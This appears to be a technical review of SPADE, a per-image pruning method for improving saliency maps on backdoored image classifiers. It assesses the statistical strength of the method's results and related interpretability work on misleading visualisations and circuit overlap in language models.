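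Moakhar and colleagues call these results initial and say they show gains. A clear gain would have been surprising, because pruning only the final layer of ResNet50 raised the Trojan AUC by just 0.1 points. They don't say how they chose the sparsity ratio for the head, so it is unclear whether they carried over an earlier setting or retuned it. They also don't say whether it is the dense model's decision or the trace's that has to change. The test provides very little evidence about what SPADE would do in the inner layers of a transformer, where most of the computation takes place.

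### Replications and relatives

No independent replication of SPADE seems to have appeared by October 2026, so all the scores above come from its developers, Moakhar and colleagues. They have published their code with one backdoored model and a notebook that runs the method, which makes part of the work fairly easy to check. To check the other datasets and networks, a replicator would first have to plant new patches.

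Nobody appears to have pruned the individual weights of a vision transformer or a large language model for one input, as SPADE does. Computing time is an obvious obstacle for the largest language models, because SPADE would have to repeat hours of pruning for every prompt. It is less of an obstacle for vision transformers, which are often only a few times larger than ConvNext-T.

*DD-CAM* (2026) produces a sparse explanation for one image in a vision transformer by removing patch tokens, the vectors that represent small squares of the image, rather than by pruning weights. It searches for a minimal set of tokens that is enough to keep the prediction. The search removes tokens only at the input to the last transformer block, so everything before that block needs to run only once. In convolutional networks, the method removes channels of the last convolutional layer in the same way.

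The most closely related work on a language model is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026). They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter model into many simple matrices, called subcomponents, which add up to the original weights. They train this split so that any one input needs only a few subcomponents. They can then prune the subcomponents for a specific behaviour, such as choosing between "his" and "her" or closing a bracket.

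SPADE's solver gives the surviving weights new values for each photo, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues fix the pieces once and vary only which ones are selected for each input. During training, they also test removing unneeded pieces in whichever combinations damage the output most, which SPADE doesn't do. But this training is a large job that must finish before anyone can explain a single prediction, while SPADE can start with any trained network for which suitable ratios exist.

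*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examines failures of large language models, reverses SPADE's order by computing influence scores before pruning. It first computes how much each token influences the others from layer to layer in the dense model, then deletes the weak links from the resulting graph and keeps only those that lead to the final prediction. Even heavy pruning of the graph can't distort the model's output, because the model itself doesn't change. But pruning afterward also can't remove irrelevant paths before the scores are computed, which is how SPADE is supposed to help.

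Other recent work on vision transformers looks for structure that holds across many images. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds one circuit per class, using ImageNet photos in which software has erased the object and filled in the background. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces the most influential neurons from layer to layer and then uses them to decide what to prune.

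Zhang pruned the vision transformer DeiT-III the same way for all images, and the circuits for individual classes did not shrink. In the unpruned model, a class circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. After pruning with a method called Wanda and retraining, circuits that matched the model's decisions equally well were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger.

Deletion scores could also be misleading if SPADE is tried on a vision transformer. Zhang's pruned models got better (lower) scores, but they lost confidence when pixels were removed in any order, even a random one, so the scores didn't prove that the maps had improved. Moakhar and colleagues avoid this problem on ResNet50 by measuring confidence on the dense model.

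When whole-model pruning improves saliency maps, the best amount of pruning depends on the saliency method. Suwal and colleagues found that the raw gradient benefited most at about 20% pruning, while Integrated Gradients needed more. We can't predict from either study how per-image pruning would work in a vision transformer, because on ResNet50 pruning for all photos and pruning for one had opposite effects on the average map.

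## How much do the ablation and transfer tables prove?

Moakhar and colleagues' tables leave little doubt that SPADE improves saliency maps for emoji patches on ResNet50. They are weaker evidence that it would help as much with another network or another kind of mistake, partly because of how the researchers tuned SPADE and partly because of what they didn't repeat.

### Tuning on one side only

For each saliency method, Moakhar and colleagues searched for the pruning ratios that gave the highest Trojan AUC, then reported results on that same metric. The dense model has no pruning ratios to tune. This could favour SPADE, because the chosen ratios may happen to suit the photos used in the search, or may suit emoji patches better than other kinds of evidence.

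The chosen settings may suit the test photos partly by luck, but this probably matters little. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare choosing settings on the test data with choosing them on separate data. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test data raised each architecture's average accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points. In 48% of runs both procedures gave the same accuracy, nearly always because they had chosen the same settings. Rankings hardly changed when every competitor was tuned on the test data, but tuning only one of them this way favours it. Fregonara and colleagues tried 30 random settings per run, and they warn that scores could be inflated more by a search that builds on its own earlier results, which SPADE's layer-by-layer search does.

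SPADE's run on 21,121 photos is a more direct check, because the search used only about 100 photos and so can have included hardly any of these. LRP's gain was 6.4 points, close to its gain of 7.2 points on 111 photos.

There is also some evidence that the ratios work beyond emoji patches. On average, ratios tuned on the insertion score raised that score hardly any more than ratios tuned on patches, and they did worse for five of the ten saliency methods. Gradient × input, for example, scored 41.04 with the patch ratios, 34.94 with the insertion ratios and 37.36 on the dense model. This makes it less likely that tuning alone produced SPADE's gain.

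SPADE also improves results without a new search. The fixed schedule kept 60% of the gain on ResNet50, the ImageNet ratios worked on Food-101, and the visualisations for the volunteers needed no tuning. But the schedule has worked only with the accurate solver on ResNet50, and there is no untuned ImageNet result for MobileNet-V2 or ConvNext-T. For a developer using ResNet50 without a search, the schedule's 3.4 points are a better estimate of the benefit than the headline 5.5.

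Moakhar and colleagues could also have searched for good settings for the dense model's explanations. Occlusion needs a rectangle size, LIME needs a way to divide the photo into regions, and a blur would remove speckle from a gradient map. Because the patch is a single square, a well-chosen blur might raise the Trojan AUC considerably. They don't mention tuning any settings of this kind.

Weak baselines are a common problem in machine learning. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) reports that in image classification with little data, tuning improved baselines by large margins over their published results but changed the results of newly proposed methods much less. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), careful tuning shrank the differences between competing methods. Readers often can't check how well baselines were tuned. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault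 Prediction* (2024), a survey of one field, found no article that gave the best settings for its baselines.

### How many independent results are there?

On ResNet50, SPADE improved all ten saliency methods. If pruning made no real difference and each method were equally likely to gain or lose, the probability of ten gains would be 1/1,024, the same as ten heads in ten coin tosses. Ten losses would be equally likely, so the two-sided probability is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. This calculation, called a sign test, assumes that the ten results are independent.

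The saliency methods are not independent. All eight improved on MobileNet-V2, which gives a probability of 0.008. Counting the raw gradient and its near-duplicate, Guided Backprop, as one method raises this to 0.016. On ResNet50, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are a similar pair, with ImageNet scores that differ by at most 0.1 points both before and after pruning.

Moakhar and colleagues sort their ten methods into three groups, based on whether they use gradients, masking or a mixture of approaches. If the ten methods amount to only three independent ones, the probability that all three improve or all three get worse by chance is 2/8, or 0.25.

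A fairly weak correlation is enough to reduce ten results to three. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, use a standard formula for the variance of an average of k results, each with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them:

variance of the average = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

This equals the variance of an average of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent results. Ten methods with a correlation of 0.26 are equivalent to about three independent results, and even a hundred methods with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two. Calculating the correlation for SPADE requires the scores for each photo, but the paper gives only averages.

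A two-sided sign test on three results can't give a probability below 0.25, so getting 0.25 isn't evidence against SPADE. The test also ignores the size of each gain, so the raw gradient's 8.3-point gain counts the same as Guided GradCAM's 0.3-point gain.

Counting how many methods improved is more misleading where the results are mixed. In the insertion test on clean photos, eight of ten methods improved. Even if all ten are independent, the two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is 0.11. For deletion, seven improved, and the probability is 0.34.

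The trained networks are a better unit to count. There are seven, one for each combination of architecture and dataset, and the average AUC rose in all of them. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability that all seven would change in the same direction is 0.016. Moakhar and colleagues tuned the ratios for the three ImageNet networks on the score they report, and without those networks the probability is 0.125.

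### What the averages leave unknown

Most of the AUC tables average over 100 to 150 photos. None includes a confidence interval, and Moakhar and colleagues don't report training any backdoored network a second time.

An average gain of 5 points could mean that every photo gains 5, or that half of them gain 20 and the other half lose 10. A developer who wants to explain one photo would trust SPADE much less in the second case. The spread also determines how easily chance could have produced the average. If the gain had a standard deviation of 10 points across photos, ResNet50's average gain of 5.5 on 111 photos would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7 to 7.4. The interval for ConvNext-T's average gain of 1.4 on 100 CelebA photos would be −0.6 to 3.3, and it would exclude zero only if the standard deviation were less than about 7.

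For ResNet50, the gain was between 5.5 and 5.7 points on all three samples of ImageNet photos, so the choice of photos seems to matter little. This makes sense because both maps explain the same photo, so a difficult photo tends to lower both scores. The samples may overlap, though.

The choice of patches is a larger source of uncertainty. The only results for individual patches come from the run on 21,121 photos, where the gains were 2.5, 7.0, 9.9 and 6.3 points. If we treat these four patches as a random sample of the patches the researchers might have used, the 95% interval for the average gain is about 1.6 to 11.2 points. Testing the same four patches on more photos would hardly narrow this interval.

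Nobody knows how much the gain would vary if the researchers retrained the network. The retrained network might respond to a different part of the emoji, which would change the scores with and without SPADE. In the five machine learning tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues studied, the choice of data caused the most variance in accuracy. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting weights. Saliency scores may behave differently from accuracy.

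The average gain across the saliency methods is fairly stable. Giving the three groups equal weight changes it only from 5.5 to 5.8 points for ResNet50. But the gains for individual methods range from 0.3 to 9.7 points, so the average is a poor guide to the gain from a particular method.

### Settings that work alone but fail together

Moakhar and colleagues mostly changed one setting at a time. The table shows how a method could pass such checks and still fail when two settings change together. Its entries are gains in average Trojan AUC on ResNet50.

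| | Ratios from a search | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate solver | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Fast solver | 3.3 | −1 (invented) |

A developer who starts with the accurate solver and searched ratios can change either setting and keep more than half of the gain, but changing both would make the maps worse than they would be without pruning. The −1 is an invented value, because Moakhar and colleagues say only that the schedule doesn't work well with the fast solver.

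If the two losses added up, the last entry would be 5.5 − 2.1 − 2.2 = 1.2. The actual result is −1, and the difference, −1 − 1.2 = −2.2, is called the interaction. A combination can also fail without any interaction. Adding noise to the altered copies reduces the gain by 2.7 points on its own. Changing the fast solver, the schedule or the noise alone still leaves a gain, but the three losses add up to 7.0 points, more than the whole gain of 5.5.

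Testing one change at a time can also miss a benefit that two parts of a system produce only in combination, as *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), Bell, Kampman and colleagues trained image classifiers with many combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and batch size (the number of examples used per step), and found that the two settings interact. Each setting alone correlated only weakly with test accuracy (0.08 and −0.2), but accuracy stayed high as long as both rose together, and fell when either was too large for the other.

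The SPADE tables report results for three architectures on both ImageNet and CelebA. Moving from ImageNet to CelebA raises the gain by 2.6 points for ResNet50, leaves it almost unchanged for MobileNet-V2, and lowers it by 1.3 points for ConvNext-T. Some of this may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a gain that transfers between datasets on one architecture will also transfer on another.

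Many more combinations of the pruning settings are untested. Two solvers, two pruning orders, two ways of choosing ratios and six recipes for the copies give 48 combinations for ResNet50 on ImageNet alone. Moakhar and colleagues report ten of them, one without figures.

### A stronger test

Researchers could fix the settings and the measure of success before they see any results. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a study of circuits in GPT-2, and also drafted two abstracts for opposite outcomes so that neither could be presented as a surprise. For SPADE, a suitable measure would be the share of photos on which the pruned map beats the dense one. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this type of measure for comparing learning algorithms, and count a difference as meaningful if the better algorithm wins at least 75% of the time. They chose that threshold for their own tasks,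 so it would need some justification here.

The researchers could tune the ratios on emoji patches and then test them on another kind of evidence, such as a planted texture that covers half the photo. They would also run a search of the same size for the dense maps, over blur and the settings of each saliency method.

Traces from the wrong image would be a useful negative control, provided the pruning ratios don't put them at a disadvantage. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, avoids this problem by fitting its controls with the same procedure as the real signal. Doing the same for SPADE would require a separate ratio search for each source of images. Since that search could leave the network dense, the researchers should also compare the sources at several fixed ratios, including mild ones.

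*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, recommends another control, in which researchers apply the interpretability method to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about the patch, so if pruning raised its Trojan AUC too, part of SPADE's gain would probably come from maps that follow conspicuous shapes more closely.

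To find interactions, the researchers would also need to test combinations of settings. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis, in which they repeat a study under every reasonable combination of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) warns that large numbers of poor combinations can obscure the reasonable ones. For example, the analysis should leave out pruning block 3 of ResNet50 to 0.99, since nobody who had seen the result would choose it. The combinations aren't a random sample, so Mahale computes no p-values across them.

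Four settings with two options each give 16 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* describes a way to test only eight and still estimate the effect of each setting separately, but those eight can't fully separate the interactions. For instance, an interaction between solver and ratios would look the same as one between pruning order and copies. All 16 are worth running if interactions are the main concern.

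Running the full grid on five separately trained networks, each with new patches and 100 photos, requires 8,000 traces for one saliency method. At the published speeds, the half that uses the accurate solver would take about 46 days on one GPU, and the half that uses the fast solver would take less than four hours. Training the networks and searching for ratios would add to this. Dropping the accurate solver would save most of the time, but it would rule out MobileNet-V2, where the fast solver brought no gain.

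## Can a pruned network keep the prediction but lose the network's own reasons?

Even if SPADE's gain held up under every combination of settings, its traces could still reach the right label by a route that the dense model does not use. Khakzar and colleagues raised this objection to pruning in 2021, two years before SPADE. It concerns methods that look for a small group of neurons that leaves the network's output unchanged:

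minimise L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)) subject to ‖m‖₀ ≤ κ

Φ(x) is the output for input x, and a is the list of all the neurons' activations. The mask m has a 1 for each neuron that stays and a 0 for each one the method switches off. κ is the number of neurons that may stay, and L measures how far the two outputs differ. The formula compares only the final outputs, so it doesn't limit what may change between the input and the output.

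### How pruning can wake a silent neuron

For any given photo, many neurons in a ReLU network output zero. Khakzar and colleagues call these neurons "dead", but "silent" is more accurate because the same neurons may fire for the next photo. The researchers prove that a silent neuron has a Shapley value of zero, where the Shapley value is the average effect of adding the neuron to each possible set of other neurons in its layer. This is because the neuron already sends zero to the next layer, so switching it off changes nothing. It therefore doesn't belong in an explanation of the output for that photo.

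Pruning can still select a false route, because removing one neuron may remove whatever was suppressing another. In the boat example, the false route matched the output as well as the true one did. The false route can even score better on the pruning objective.

Suppose a network recognises cats with three detectors. On one photo, the ear detector outputs 3, the cushion detector 4 and the lamp detector 1. Neuron P adds the ear and lamp outputs, which gives 4. Neuron Q subtracts five times the lamp output from the cushion output, which gives −1, and ReLU turns that into 0. The "cat" output is P + Q = 4.

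A pruning method may keep two of these five neurons. If it keeps the ears and P, the output falls to 3, because P loses the lamp's contribution. If it keeps the cushion and Q, the output is exactly 4. The objective therefore selects the cushion, although blanking out the cushion in the photo would not change the dense model's output.

Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds such routes. Like PruneGrad, it scores each neuron by the size of its activation times its gradient. It then removes the neurons with the lowest score above zero, computes new scores and repeats. It deliberately keeps the neurons with a score of zero, which a sensible algorithm would remove first, because they might become active later.

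| Neuron | Activation at first | Score at first | Activation without the lamp | Score without the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cushion | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | removed | |
| P | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The algorithm removes the lamp first, and Q becomes active. The ears and P now tie for the lowest score, so the algorithm removes both, leaving the cushion and Q.

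Khakzar and colleagues ran this algorithm on the classifier VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, removing 90% of the neurons. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been silent in the original network. This shows that the objective allows such solutions in a real network, but not that an ordinary pruning method would find them. The 69% is also less striking because a random tenth of the neurons would include many silent ones too.

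### Routing gates and their starting value

The results for distillation-guided routing, the 2018 method of Wang and colleagues, are more worrying because researchers had used it in earnest. Each channel's gate is a non-negative weight that multiplies its activation and, as *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) explains, indicates how critical the channel is. For each image, the method adjusts the gates λ to minimise

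L(Φ(x), Φ(x; λ ⊙ a)) + γ × (sum of all gates)

The first term keeps the prediction close to the original, and the second pushes every gate towards zero. The network's weights stay fixed. At the end, the channels with the largest gates form the path.

Wang and colleagues started every gate at 1 and did not discuss this choice. Khakzar and colleagues found that the starting values strongly affect which neurons are selected. When the gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons were originally inactive. The paths drifted much further from the originally active neurons when the gates started at random values between 0 and 1.

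The cat example suggests why. If all gates start at 1, the search begins with the original network, where Q is inactive. Q's gate then has no effect on the prediction, so the penalty steadily shrinks it unless the lamp's gate first falls far enough to activate Q. If the gates start at random values, the lamp's gate may start at 0.5. With the cushion's gate close to 1, Q then receives about 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and is active before the first step.

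Khakzar and colleagues used feature visualisation on networks restricted to the paths to see what the paths respond to. At 98% sparsity, the randomly started path produced something like noise for a photo of figs. For a bird photo, its top neuron in the last convolutional layer had nothing to do with the bird. The path started from gates of 1 did better, and its top neuron responded to feathers. They believe this starting value is why the paths of Wang and colleagues looked meaningful. The 2018 results may well stand, but they depend on the gates' starting value, which is not part of the objective.

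Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, also object that routing paths are not guaranteed to preserve the mechanism behind the original prediction. They describe the method as training a second model, which would make the concern more obvious. But the VGG-16 results show that adjusting gates on fixed weights is enough to change the mechanism.

### Selecting neurons by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose choosing neurons by how much each contributes to the original network's output. The simpler version, NeuronMCT, uses the same score as the perverse algorithm but ranks the neurons only once, before removing any. Silent neurons score zero and can't enter the path. In the cat example, NeuronMCT keeps P and the ears, with scores of 4 and 3. The other version, NeuronIntGrad, averages the gradient over 50 steps as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. This average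 approximates the Shapley value.

Khakzar and colleagues freeze neurons outside the path at their original activations instead of setting them to zero, so the lamp still supplies its 1 to P and suppresses Q. No inactive neuron can become active, and the gradient flows only through the selected neurons. They prove that the resulting network is linear in a small region around the photo, so its gradient there is constant. They use this "pathway gradient" as a saliency map.

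The frozen network reproduces the output for this photo whichever neurons the method selects, so a matching output is no evidence for the selection. The absence of silent neurons is no evidence either, because the scoring rule guarantees it. The score can also be too low for neurons that matter because they suppress others. Switching off the lamp neuron would raise the output from 4 to 7, but its score is only 1, because Q stays silent when the lamp neuron's activation changes slightly.

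The evidence for the method has to come from tests of the maps, such as weight randomisation, which checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Khakzar and colleagues replaced the weights of a ResNet50 with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared each new map with the original. If the map barely changes, it can't be explaining the network. Guided Backprop is known to fail this test, while both versions of the pathway gradient passed it on 1,000 ImageNet images. Passing rules out one serious fault, but a map that depends on the weights can still be wrong.

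They also ran the remove-and-retrain test, deleting between 10% and 90% of the pixels. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, so lower is better.

| Saliency map | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.702 | 0.243 |
| GradCAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| NeuronMCT | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| NeuronIntGrad | 0.574 | 0.099 |
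| NeuronIntGrad, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 |

Integrated Gradients does much better on neurons than on pixels. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that this is because a neuron represents a group of related pixels, while removing one pixel of an object changes little. GradCAM does about as well as the unsmoothed versions, and its maps are naturally smooth. Since smoothing also helps NeuronIntGrad, some of the difference between methods may come from smoothness alone.

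These results support selection by contribution, but they do not test pruning. Khakzar and colleagues made no saliency maps from the pruned pathways because they considered it senseless to use pathways that lack critical information. SPADE's scores show that pruning can produce good maps, at least with a different objective.

### Does the objection reach SPADE?

SPADE's solver tries to reproduce every layer's weighted sums, including the negative sums of silent neurons. In a simplified version of the cat example, the solver can keep two of the four connections into P and Q but doesn't correct the remaining weights as it normally would. Cutting both connections into Q changes Q's sum from −1 to 0, for a squared error of 1. Keeping only the cushion's connection to Q would change Q's sum from −1 to 4 and P's from 4 to 0, for a squared error of 25 + 16 = 41. This larger error rules out the false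 route, which the same objective allowed when applied to the whole network.

This protection is incomplete because the solver doesn't treat zero as a special value. A neuron whose sum rises from −0.1 to 0.1 starts to fire, yet the change adds only 0.04 to the error. One such neuron hardly matters, but a large layer may have many with sums just below zero.

The pruned layers also have to work together, because in the finished trace each one receives inputs from other pruned layers. Suppose the solver leaves both of Q's connections untouched, but pruning an earlier layer lowers the lamp detector's output from 1 to 0.7. Q then receives 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 and becomes active, even though its own layer has no fitting error. Pruning the layers in order could correct for this.

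All of this is inferred from the objective rather than measured. Moakhar and colleagues don't report how many silent neurons their traces contain. Checking that a trace keeps the dense model's prediction wouldn't answer the question, because the perverse algorithm also keeps that prediction.

The high Trojan AUC is somewhat better evidence. If woken neurons carried much of the signal and responded to the background, the gradient would highlight the background and the score would fall. But the score would not detect woken neurons that respond to the patch. An experiment by Vu and colleagues shows that pixel-level explanations can reveal little about a network's mechanism. They trained two small networks to tell even digits from odd ones, after first training one of them to recognise individual digits. The two networks were hard to tell apart by their predictions or pixel-level explanations,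 but the last-layer activations formed clearer groups by digit in the network with the earlier training.

With little compute, a researcher could run the photo through the dense model and the trace, and count the neurons that output zero in the dense model but a positive number in the trace. These neurons' share of the trace's output would matter more than their number, and the contribution scores of Khakzar and colleagues could estimate that share.

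Until someone makes such a count, pruning only the last block of ResNet50 is the safer choice. All activations in the first three blocks then match those in the dense model, so inactive neurons can become active only from the fourth block on. On emoji patches, this setting kept almost all of the gain.

### What happens when the whole network loses weights

The same question applies to ordinary pruning, which removes the same weights for every input, and the evidence is mixed. Suwal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and repeatedly removed its smallest weights. Accuracy barely fell, from 84.15% before pruning to 83.99% with 70% of the weights removed.

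One test used a method called CRAFT to see what the network responded to when it predicted "parachute". CRAFT takes small crops from images that the network gives this label, sorts the network's activations on those crops into concepts, and estimates how much each concept affects the output. In the unpruned network, the main concepts were brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky. From 30% pruning onward, canopies increasingly shared a concept with unrelated textures or water. At 70%, the top concept still contained parachutes, but most of the others were mixed or irrelevant, and some showed text.

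Yet the faithfulness score for Integrated Gradients was highest at 50% to 70% pruning. The score measures how far accuracy falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed. These two results are compatible because the score tests each map against the pruned network it came from, so a map can score well even if pruning has changed what the network relies on.

The parachute result is suggestive at best, since Suwal and colleagues judged the concepts by eye and for only one class. After each round of pruning, they also reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network. They therefore compared separately trained networks, which may differ for reasons other than pruning. Retraining the dense network from different random weights would show how much the concepts vary without pruning.

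SPADE does no retraining, so Tan's (2024) *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning* is a closer comparison. According to Suwal and colleagues, Tan found that pruning without retraining can make explanations collapse while the predictions stay stable. Suwal and colleagues also cite more favourable results from Weber and colleagues (2023), who saw less noise in GradCAM maps after moderate pruning of VGG-16, and from Frankle and Bau (2019), who found that a heavily pruned ResNet50 kept most of the concepts that people can recognise. These studies show that accuracy is a poor guide to whether explanations have changed, but they don't show that pruning usually makes explanations worse.

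### Networks built to mislead visualisations

Someone may also build a network so that its explanations are wrong from the start. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to the image network InceptionV1 that changes a neuron's visualisation but not its response to photos. In their example, F is the original feather neuron, D is a donut neuron, and E is a classifier that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images of a visualisation. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

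B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

When the input is a photo, E is 1, which pushes B below zero, so A equals F. During a visualisation, E is 0, which pushes C below zero, so A equals D. A developer who visualises A therefore sees a donut, even though A responds to feathers on any real photo. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to shuffle the visualisations of the entire last layer, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

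A second trick needed no classifier. It added filters to a ResNet50 layer that stay inactive on natural images but respond to the unusually strong activations that visualisations cause. All 512 units in the layer then had almost the same visualisation, and accuracy did not change.

Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary InceptionV1, which matters more because few developers will face a sabotaged network. They compared each layer's activations for a class visualisation with its activations for photos of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, these differed about as much as activations for photos of different classes. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images. That may be too strong for the earliest layers, where a synthetic image can lack natural textures without misleading anyone, but they found the same mismatch in layers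 that respond to parts of objects.

They also prove that knowing which inputs excite a unit most and least, and how it responds to them, is not enough to predict its response to other inputs. For a general neural network, one can't even tell whether a new response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. A SPADE trace is a neural network, so the proof covers it too. But SPADE's visualisations are only meant to show what matters to a neuron in one photo.

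Moakhar and colleagues leave networks with such gated circuits to future work. Judging by the solver's objective, SPADE would probably remove the donut, because almost every altered copy of a feather photo still counts as natural. B therefore outputs zero throughout the batch, and the solver can cut B's connection to A without changing A's input.

It is less certain that the feather would appear. If the pruned classifier still recognises synthetic images, C stays inactive, the search for an activating image has no gradient to follow, and the result is noise. But the solver fits the classifier's layers only to copies on which the answer is 1, so the pruned classifier may output 1 for every input. C would then become active, and the visualisation would show a feather. In that case, SPADE would give the right picture because the trace had lost part of the dense model's behaviour and because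 C, which is inactive for synthetic images in the dense model, had become active for them.

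## Do single-prompt circuits in language models agree across inputs, tasks and models?

Moakhar and colleagues don't report how much the traces of two photos overlap, and in their only test on text they pruned just the last step of BERT. But several groups have directly compared the circuits of different prompts in language models. A circuit found from one prompt is more useful if it also appears for similar prompts but not for unrelated tasks.

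### From a prompt to a circuit

A transformer turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network of neurons that works on each token separately. Every head and block reads a token's current list, known as the residual stream, and adds its output to that list, so any component can influence any later one.

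The nodes of a circuit can be whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single neurons inside the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 234 components (eight heads and one MLP block in each of 26 layers) and about 240,000 MLP neurons.

Activation patching measures how much one node matters for one prompt:

1. Take a prompt such as "Ann and Ben met, and Ben gave the book to", where the right answer is "Ann".
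2. Write a corrupted version with a different answer, here "Ann and Ben met, and Ann gave the book to".
3. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations of every node.
4. Run the first prompt again, but give one node its activation from the corrupted prompt.
5. Record how much the log-probability of "Ann" changes.

Step 4 needs a separate run for every node, or about 350,000 runs per prompt for the neurons of Qwen3-4B. Patching the connections between components is also slow. Wu and Barez (2026) report in *Query Circuits* that one such method took about five hours to find the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large.

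EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) estimates the effect for all nodes at once. It multiplies the change in a node's activation by an average gradient:

score of node c = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂a_c, with each gradient taken at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

Here x is the original prompt, x′ the corrupted one, a_c the activation of node c, and L the log-probability of the right answer. The token embeddings z and z′ are the lists of numbers that represent the two prompts at the model's input. The sum runs over k = 0 to m − 1, so the method takes gradients at m points on the path from the corrupted prompt to the original.

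A small example shows why one gradient isn't enough. Suppose L rises one-for-one with a node's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers L by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so a score based on that gradient alone would be zero. If the activation changes evenly between the two values, EAP-IG with m = 5 takes gradients at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. These gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true change of −1.

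### Which nodes recur from prompt to prompt?

Li and Subramani used EAP-IG with m = 5 and kept the top K% of nodes for each prompt. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification (IOI, the task with Ann and Ben), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B.

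The task circuit contains every node that appears in at least P% of the 1,000 circuits for a task. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. Suppose four prompts have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, E} and {A, B, F}. At P = 50%, the task circuit is {A, B, C}. It covers all of the first circuit and two thirds of each of the others, so reuse is 75%. At P = 100%, only A remains, and reuse falls to 33%.

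With K = 10% and P = 50%, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. Even 3.9% is above chance, because if each circuit were a random tenth of the nodes, almost no node would appear in half of the circuits and reuse would be about zero. But most of the important neurons for one prompt are likely to be missing from the task circuit.

The figure for components is high partly because there are few MLP blocks to choose from. A circuit with 10% of Gemma 2 2B's components has 24 nodes, and nearly all the nodes EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22. The effect is weaker in the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads make up half or more of each task circuit.

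Reuse can also be high when a model performs a task poorly. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B during training and found the highest reuse within the first 32 billion of about four trillion tokens. At that stage, the model's accuracy on addition, ARC and the colour questions was still close to chance.

### Does a circuit belong to its task?

To test whether task circuits matter, Li and Subramani set all the nodes in each circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 200 new prompts. As a control, they zeroed a random set of nodes from outside the circuit, matched to it in size and mix. Necessity is the accuracy without the random set minus the accuracy without the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. For example, if the intact model gets 80% right, the model without the random set 60%, and the model without the circuit 20%, necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5.

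A node can be necessary for addition merely because the model can't do anything without it. The specificity gap, which tests for this, is the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit minus the average drop in that accuracy after removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

The table gives the results at K = 10% and P = 50%. RelP (relevance patching) is a second attribution method that replaces the ordinary gradient with a relevance signal like LRP's.

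| Nodes and method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG's component circuits, removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. We would expect this if every circuit contains most of the MLP blocks, since a model can hardly do anything without them. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. The other three are attention heads, and one of them mainly attends to the start-of-text marker, from which we learn little about any particular task.

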